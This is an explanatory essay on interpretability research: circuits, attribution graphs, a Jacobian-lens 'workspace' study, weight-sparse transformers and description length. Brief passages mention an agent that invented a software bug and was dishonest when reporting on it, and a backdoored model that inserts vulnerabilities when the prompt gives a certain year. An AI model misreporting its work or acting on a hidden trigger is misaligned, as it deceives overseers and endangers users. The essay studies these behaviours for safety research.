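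The experiment could also find a stable core of common features surrounded by activity that each SAE divides up differently. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs already look somewhat like this, and Nanda similarly describes a legible structure with a long tail of messy rules. Researchers could then replace everything outside the core with its average value and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the predictions hardly get worse, the core would be enough for most purposes. If they get much worse, even a careful list of clean units would describe only part of how the model works.

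## Whether explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

A correct list of units would not explain how the units work together. Researchers usually study these interactions one behaviour or one prompt at a time and hope to combine the explanations later. The combined explanation can be wrong even if every part of it is right.

### How correct pieces can make a wrong whole

Suppose a model can answer a question using either of two attention heads. Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will measure an effect of zero for each, even though removing both destroys the answer. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either one destroys the answer, and the two separate effects add up to 200% of the behaviour. Researchers can therefore measure each head's effect accurately and still learn little from the sum about what the heads do together.

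Small errors also build up when an explanation has many steps. Suppose there are twenty steps, each right on 95% of inputs, and the errors are independent. All twenty steps are then right on only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of inputs. To get the whole chain right on 90% of inputs, each step would have to be right on about 99.5%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. With the same 95% accuracy per step, the chain could be right on as many as 95% of inputs if all the steps fail on the same difficult ones, or on none if no two steps fail on the same input.

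Every explanation is based on a particular set of inputs. Two circuits found on different inputs may share a component that does something different in each, and neither study would show what that component does on a third kind of text.

### Two early circuits

The best-known early circuit in a language model comes from a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should output "Mary", the indirect object, and the researchers measured how much higher it scored "Mary" than "John".

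They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Gao compares this 2022 circuit with the much smaller ones in his group's sparse models.

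Wang and colleagues also removed all the name mover heads. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. This was an early example of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 when they removed whole attention layers from a language model and a later layer compensated. They saw it even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so rewards having backups.

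Self-repair makes it hard to tell when a list of parts is complete. A backup head has almost no effect until another head fails, so someone who removes one head at a time will miss it. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 experiments, and testing every group of three would take 487,344. Large models have far more heads, and their MLPs would need testing too.

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions and found heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer. On ordinary questions, they could greatly simplify what these heads compute without hurting performance. The simplified version seemed partly to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "third item".

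If the heads used only position, replacing the answer labels A to D with random letters should make no difference. With random letters, however, the explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The study showed that circuit analysis can find relevant parts in a large model, but also that an explanation can fit one format very well and still be wrong about what the parts do in general.

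### Replacing neurons with features

Both circuits used whole attention heads as their units, and a head can do many different things, so later work built circuits from learned features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built such circuits for the indirect object task and two others in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method behind the Dallas and rabbit examples, which they had developed for much larger models.

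The method uses transcoders, which take the input of an MLP layer and predict its output using sparse features. A transcoder therefore stands in for the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single set of activations. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

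They first replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with up to 10 million such features. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the features' output and the original model's. They also fix the attention patterns at the original model's values for that prompt. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee a match even if the features were useless.

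With attention fixed, the influence of one active feature on a later one is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it. An attribution graph shows active features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs as nodes, and the influences between them as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the parts that most affect the output.

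### From Dallas to Austin

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" in the Dallas example receives these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas, directly | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Error terms | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

According to the graph, removing Texas will lower the total to 2.0. Removing Dallas takes away its direct influence of 0.3 and also weakens Texas. If Dallas supplies 80% of the input to Texas, then Texas falls from 5 to 1 and its influence from 2.0 to 0.4. The total therefore falls by 1.9, to 2.1, which is far more than the 0.3 on Dallas's direct arrow. Nobody can say what the 0.5 from the error terms represents.

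Lindsey and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on the original model. Besides the experiments with Dallas and California described earlier, they inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, and the model gave completions that were not capitals. They had named and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects before that layer always match the graph and don't test it. They regard the effect on the model's output as the best evidence. These experiments support the two-step explanation, but they usually change a group of features at once, which is much coarser than the graph's predictions.

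### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues highlight graphs from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. The reconstruction error was 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the method used 30 million features, and 11.5% in the small model.

Ameisen and colleagues also use two scores to measure how much of a graph error terms account for. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. The table gives both scores for one prompt, using cross-layer transcoders and ordinary single-layer ones. The path lengths come from a different prompt.

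| | Cross-layer | Single-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average number of steps from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two methods explain nearly the same share of each step, but the single-layer graph explains much less of the whole path. This is roughly the gap expected if errors accumulate as in the earlier illustration, since 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40. The comparison is rough because it combines averages from two prompts.

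Cross-layer features keep the errors down mainly by making paths shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the concept step by step.

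Cutting a graph down to a readable size makes it even less complete. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Errors also accumulate when researchers use a graph to predict the effects of a change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew substantially over further layers, and larger dictionaries increased the errors in the size of the effects. So a dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's computation more accurately.

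On some prompts, the error terms hide nearly all of the model's computation. One user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are often the most important for safety.

### Attention and later extensions

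Because the method takes attention patterns as given, its graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, a mechanism researchers had already worked out in simpler models.

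The researchers had the same difficulty with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the option "1945" but not to anything that explained how the model identified that option as correct. The researchers found three features by hand that fire on correct answers and showed that these matter, but they could only guess at the rest. Multiple-choice answering, which Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained in Chinchilla two years earlier, still had no complete explanation.

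Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). How strongly one position attends to another depends on the activations at both, so pairs of features, one from each position, can explain it. Their method describes attention patterns using these pairs and adds this information to attribution graphs. This makes the account more complete but also longer, because two positions with 100 active features each give 10,000 pairs to consider.

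Other groups can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

### Joining graphs from different prompts

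An attribution graph describes one prompt. To explain a behaviour in general, researchers have to find what its graphs have in common, which can be difficult because the graphs may contain different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many features promote that word, but none was active on all twelve prompts. Larger transcoders also had more specific features. Groups labelled "say during" in two graphs may therefore consist of different features, and the researcher decides that the groups are the same.

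One could instead study the weights between features, most of which don't depend on the prompt. But many of the largest weights connect features that never occur together, so they don't affect what the model does. These are the interference weights that superposition would produce. The researchers filtered them out by also considering how often two features are active together, which made the connections easier to interpret. But this filter hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably turns another off is rarely active at the same time as it.

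Combining explanations of parts worked best for addition. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The circuit behind 36 + 59 was part of a general scheme, so the individual findings did combine into a broader explanation.

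Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could list every problem and check each feature on all of them. They still made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text. For instance, they thought a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes in a refusal circuit would be much harder to find.

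### A claim about the whole model

A more recent result starts from a pattern across the whole model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's models do some of their reasoning through a small, shared set of representations. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they can all read from. Gurnee and colleagues compare how the models and the brain function, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

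They find these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Suppose one changes the activations at some layer very slightly. The Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in the final layer would change as a result, at the same position and at later ones. Researchers average this table over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer).

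Reading an activation h means computing Jh and passing the result through the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging matters because a direction might promote a word on a single prompt only for reasons specific to that prompt.

The lens also gives each token its own direction, which researchers can use to change an activation. Suppose the directions for China and France are at right angles and have length 1, and an activation has a component of 6 along the China direction and 1 along the France direction. Swapping the two components changes them to 1 and 6 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

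Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps on questions that require an unspoken step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

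The spider direction might have contained some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step worked about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the intermediate step before it has worked out the answer.

A second experiment tested whether the lens had found the part of a representation that affects the model's answer. Without using the lens, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied each unspoken step, such as China, in different ways. They split each average into a part that a few lens directions could express, which held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part, such as China's for France's, led to the answer that matched the new step on 90 prompts.

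| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Part that lens directions can express | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

In the third row, later layers could compute the new country from the rest of the activation and add it to the lens part. Holding the lens part fixed, as in the last row, prevents this and so gives the best evidence that the model's reasoning depends on the small part. It is also one way to deal with self-repair, because it blocks the route by which later layers might compensate.

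The same swap works for different questions, which is the result most relevant to adding up explanations. Replacing the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent made the model answer with China's for all three. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It was most reliable for countries and worked poorly for numbers. A circuit for capitals and a circuit for languages therefore seem to use the same representation of a country, at least some of the time. If this is common, researchers could describe that representation once instead of once per circuit.

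### What the workspace leaves out

The workspace is a small part of what the models do. The lens directions active at any one time, usually about 25, account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows almost nothing readable, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token.

Many tasks don't depend on the lens directions. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped the lens direction for Spanish with the one for French, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the model also represents the language somewhere the swap doesn't reach. Removing the ten strongest lens directions from each position left most predictions of ordinary text intact, although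 in the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

Even within the workspace, the lens gives a list of words without showing how they are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether there are eight legs or eight spiders. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. They don't know how a representation enters the workspace, and they can't predict which tasks will need the workspace.

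Part of the evidence may also follow from how the lens works. Its directions are those to which the rest of the model is, on average, most sensitive when it produces a word, so it is not surprising that changing them alters what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. This may also explain their finding that, in the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. The swaps of intermediate steps are better evidence, because the output word that changes is different from the words the researchers swapped.

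The most convincing support comes from a prediction. If models reason with representations of things they might say, then training a model to say different things when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when not asked. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained the model only on answers that applied ethical principles to the situation. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect.

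In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. After training, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model made no difference. The result was weaker in a second test, on deceptive instructions, where removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of a new kind of training is more fruitful than most circuit explanations.

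The findings have had little independent testing so far. Anthropic invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and their questions partly prompted some of the later findings. These discussions probably improved the paper, but they aren't a replication. *J-Space*, an explanatory article from outside the company, reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich workspace.

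### Whether the findings are converging

Some findings do support each other. Gurnee and colleagues used a different tool on Sonnet 4.5 and found the same planned rhymes and unspoken steps that attribution graphs had shown in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model planned to end a line with "fight". When the researchers swapped the planned word for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". A mechanism is less likely to be an artefact of either method when it shows up in two models under two methods with different weaknesses.

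The workspace could also help organise circuits. Researchers might describe one circuit that puts Texas into the workspace and others that use it to find a capital or a governor. This is still only a plan. The lens finds the intermediate steps without tracing the computation between them, and attribution graphs trace some of the computation but leave a large share in error terms. Nobody has measured how much of a model's behaviour the two would explain together. Adding their coverage would be a mistake, because both work best on the same kind of question, a short one with a nameable intermediate step.

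The evidence therefore suggests that researchers increasingly understand how language models organise one kind of reasoning. It doesn't yet show that they are closer to explaining a whole model, because each new behaviour still needs its own analysis and researchers have made slow progress on the parts they couldn't explain in 2023, such as how attention selects an answer. In small models, researchers have begun to use circuits to prove statements about all inputs, which is a stricter test than any in this section.

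Researchers could test whether explanations of parts add up by combining findings they have checked separately. They could write questions that require two unspoken steps, use what they know about each step to predict the effect of changing both, and publish the predictions before running the model. If each change works on 70% of questions and failures are independent, both should work on 49%. A much lower figure would mean that the steps interact in ways the separate explanations miss. If the results stayed close to the predictions as researchers added a third and a fourth step, that would be direct evidence that explanations of parts can be joined. Even then, with a success rate of 70% per step, all four changes would work together on only 24% of questions.

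## Whether models can be trained to have clean parts

So far, researchers have tried to decode finished networks. They also control how a network is designed and trained, so they could try to build one whose parts are easy to interpret from the start. Ordinary training favours mixing several concepts in one neuron, because this lets a network represent more concepts. A network with cleaner parts will therefore probably perform worse or cost more.

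### Making neurons compete

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed one function inside the MLP. The usual σ acts on each neuron separately. They replaced it with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a layer's list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the larger numbers much larger shares. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature lies along one of them, as (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), the input vector has the same length, but SoLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a vector a quarter as long. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it has its own neuron.

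Models that used SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With it, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones, and training slowed by less than 1%.

The researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

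| Model size | Interpretable, ordinary model | Interpretable, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

In the largest model, the difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

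The gains in the smaller models are also in doubt because of LayerNorm. If SoLU shrinks all of a layer's activations to a tenth of their size, LayerNorm enlarges them again, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can survive as small activations that later layers can still use. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that this partly explained the recovered performance, and that SoLU may have made some features even harder to find. They also lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron whose strong activations are clean can still have mixed weak ones, like the invented Canada neuron. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, since a constraint on one part may only move superposition elsewhere.

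### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also let only about 1 in 4 activations be nonzero.

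A network with few connections can't easily store a concept in many places, because doing so would use up connections it needs for other things. A neuron that could read from 2,048 places in the residual stream, but keeps only 1 in 100 of its weights, reads from about 20. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain between the model's parts.

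Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether the models were easier to understand. Each task was a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The connections are the nonzero weights between nodes.

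The search, called pruning, gives every node a switch. When the switch is off, the node's activation is held at its average over the training text. An optimiser adjusts the switches to keep both the number of active nodes and the errors on the task low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. As a check, the researchers fixed only the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed.

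Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It starts in the first MLP layer, where two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates which kind opened the string.

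An attention head in a later layer then carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head computes a key and a value at each position, and a query at the current position. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query is always the same positive number.

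Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, the key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, and the value is 3 for a double mark and −3 for a single one. The share of attention on the opening mark is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20) = 2,981 / 3,001 = 99.3%.

If the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs about 2.98 after a double mark and −2.98 after a single one. A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single one.

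This is a complete description of how the circuit does the task, but not of everything its parts do. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also looked at activations on all kinds of training text and found that only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly one meaning.

### A prediction about long lists

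A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough.

Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly choose a single bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a short flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

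Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. The long list caused errors in the pruned circuit, the full sparse model, and dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers predicted this failure from the circuit, it is much better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's small size.

The researchers studied only three circuits closely, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand.

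### What the sparsity costs

At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, because training could then select from more possible connections. But they had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

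Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply such blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the chip's other units. Gao and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement, but they argue that even specially designed hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

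Gao acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the sparse models are also much less clear outside the selected circuits. His group's paper calls randomly chosen nodes "somewhat interpretable" and reports that concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. So the short circuits show that some tasks have a simple mechanism, but they give little indication of how much of the model someone could explain.

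### Bridges to an ordinary model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one before every attention step and MLP. Training rewards accurate translation and also requires a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other to give nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

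They reported two tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they took a prompt with a double quotation mark and changed one channel of the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark. When they translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to output a colon, though the effect was weaker.

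Both results suggest that a channel in the sparse model can identify a useful direction in the dense one, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. Many different directions can steer a model towards the same behaviour, and the researchers picked both channels by hand. A stronger test would translate every step of a sparse circuit into the dense model and check that changing each one has the predicted effect on the next.

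### Circuits that pruning can invent

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, although the advantage was smaller and less consistent on one of the three tasks. But some of the circuits misrepresented the models they came from.

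One test used a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the right answer was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A model would have no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Pruning can do this because switching off parts of a network changes what it computes. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score of "is" after a male name and another subtracts 3. In the full model they cancel, but if pruning removes only the second, the remaining circuit predicts "is".

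Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning, and a head that attended to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the circuit. Another test used a simplified version of the indirect object task, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been using a different method.

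Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The criticism of pruning applies less to the bracket circuit, whose predictions held in the full model, than to the 16-fold difference in circuit size, which depends on pruning alone. A commenter under Drori's post proposed a stricter method, in which an adversary turns some of the discarded nodes back on and the circuit must still work. In the example above, turning the second node back on would show that the circuit was false.

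### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid inventing a circuit for a task is to start from individual weights instead of a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have an explanation. A closely related paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated process that uses a language model to look for explanations that hold over the full training distribution.

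*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested one of Gao's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This is reasonable, but in a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, it makes the total 99.9% even if no nonzero weight can be explained. The share of nonzero weights that can be explained is therefore more informative.

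This result partly answers Gao's caveat about randomly chosen parts, because it doesn't depend on circuits that someone picked for their clarity. But explanations of individual weights still have to predict what the weights do together.

### Other designs

Barez and colleagues review several designs that change other parts of the network. One makes attention sparse, so that each head attends to only a few tokens. Draye and colleagues did this by further training an existing language model, and its performance stayed close to the original's. Attribution graphs for the new model had fewer components between one feature and the next, which made them easier to analyse. This method doesn't require training a model from scratch, but it leaves the MLPs as they were.

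A sparse mixture of linear transforms replaces an MLP with a set of simple operations, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then study how the model transforms its activations, such as by rotating them to perform addition, instead of listing the features present before and after. But each operation is a large matrix, which can be hard to interpret.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, replace each single weight with a curve that training can shape. A unit then adds up the results:

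y = ψ₁(v₁) + ψ₂(v₂) + …,

where each ψ is a curve that researchers can plot. Multiplication shows why this could help. A KAN could compute x + y and x − y in one layer and apply the curves s²/4 and −s²/4 in the next, which gives xy. Someone who plotted the curves could read off the formula. Researchers have used KANs to rediscover known physical equations, but nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

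### Whether small models can teach about large ones

Nanda's team sees no sign that interpretable training will become efficient enough for the largest models, which is a good reason not to make those models' safety depend on it. Gao's plan to start with an interpretable GPT-1 doesn't require as large a gain in efficiency. He thinks researchers might find recurring patterns in small models and use them to make the method more efficient. His group's paper suggests building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, then looking for the same patterns in frontier models.

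There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. The long-list trick worked on both, and Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of model mostly struggle with the same tokens. The second finding is weak evidence, since some tokens are hard to predict by any method. SoLU gives some reason for doubt, because its benefit shrank in the largest model tested. Gao and colleagues also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case studying small models would give a misleading picture of large ones.

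They also suggest a use of the method that takes less compute: training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would not explain the whole model, but Nanda's team could judge it like any other tool, by whether it predicts when the dense model deceives or refuses better than a probe does.

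## How short a faithful description of a model can be

If some complex tasks have no simple description, as Gao and colleagues accept, an account of a capable model would have to be long even if all its parts were clean. To find out how long, researchers need a measure that counts an explanation's mistakes as well as its length, since anyone can shorten an explanation by leaving things out. One such measure is

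description length = bits needed to state the explanation + bits needed to correct it.

### A rule, a table and some exceptions

Suppose a model takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and adds them modulo 113, subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113. For 100 + 20, it answers 7. A table of all its answers takes about 87,000 bits, because there are 113², or 12,769, possible questions and each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits. The rule "Add the numbers; if the total is 113 or more, subtract 113." has 59 characters, which take 472 bits at 8 bits per character.

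Suppose the model gives random wrong answers to some questions. For each one, correcting the rule takes 13.6 bits to name the question and 6.8 bits to give the model's answer.

| Share of questions with a random answer | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 472 | 0 | 472 |
| 1% (128 questions) | 472 | 2,617 | 3,089 |
| 10% (1,277 questions) | 472 | 26,112 | 26,584 |
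| Full table, no rule | 0 | 87,087 | 87,087 |

When the rule is right 99% of the time, the list of exceptions still takes up 85% of the description. A second rule could replace the list if the exceptions followed a pattern, but they are random, so they can't be stated much more briefly.

These totals measure descriptions of the model's answers. A faithful account must also describe how the model computes them, which can make it longer. The small network that Nanda analyzed did this kind of sum with trigonometric identities, so the 59-character rule would predict its answers but misdescribe its mechanism.

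### The argument against compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers want a description of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory, and that these aims are incompatible. The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler and more efficient model. They also argue that a compressed account loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. They quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who warns that looking for explanations can lead people to overlook exceptions.

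The argument is convincing against a one-paragraph account, but a complete account only has to be much shorter than the weights. It could combine a short description of the model's algorithms with a long list of stored facts. Suppose a one-terabyte model has learned a billion facts, each of which takes 100 bits to state. The list would take 12.5 gigabytes, an eightieth of the size of the model. It would still be much too long for a person to read, since reading one fact a second for 2,000 hours a year would take about 139 years.

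A compressed account can also keep the edge cases, because the second part of the description lists them. Some even follow from the short first part. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict that a long nested list would make the model choose the wrong bracket, and it did. But a model that inserts vulnerabilities only when the prompt gives a certain year may do so through a separate mechanism, which an account of how it normally writes code would not reveal.

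Description length does not measure how much an omission matters. In the table with 128 exceptions, leaving one out shortens the account by about 20 bits, whether the omitted answer is harmless or disastrous. Researchers who look for the shortest account whose error stays below some limit will tend to drop the rarest behaviours first. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning therefore applies to any method that tolerates a small average error.

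### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

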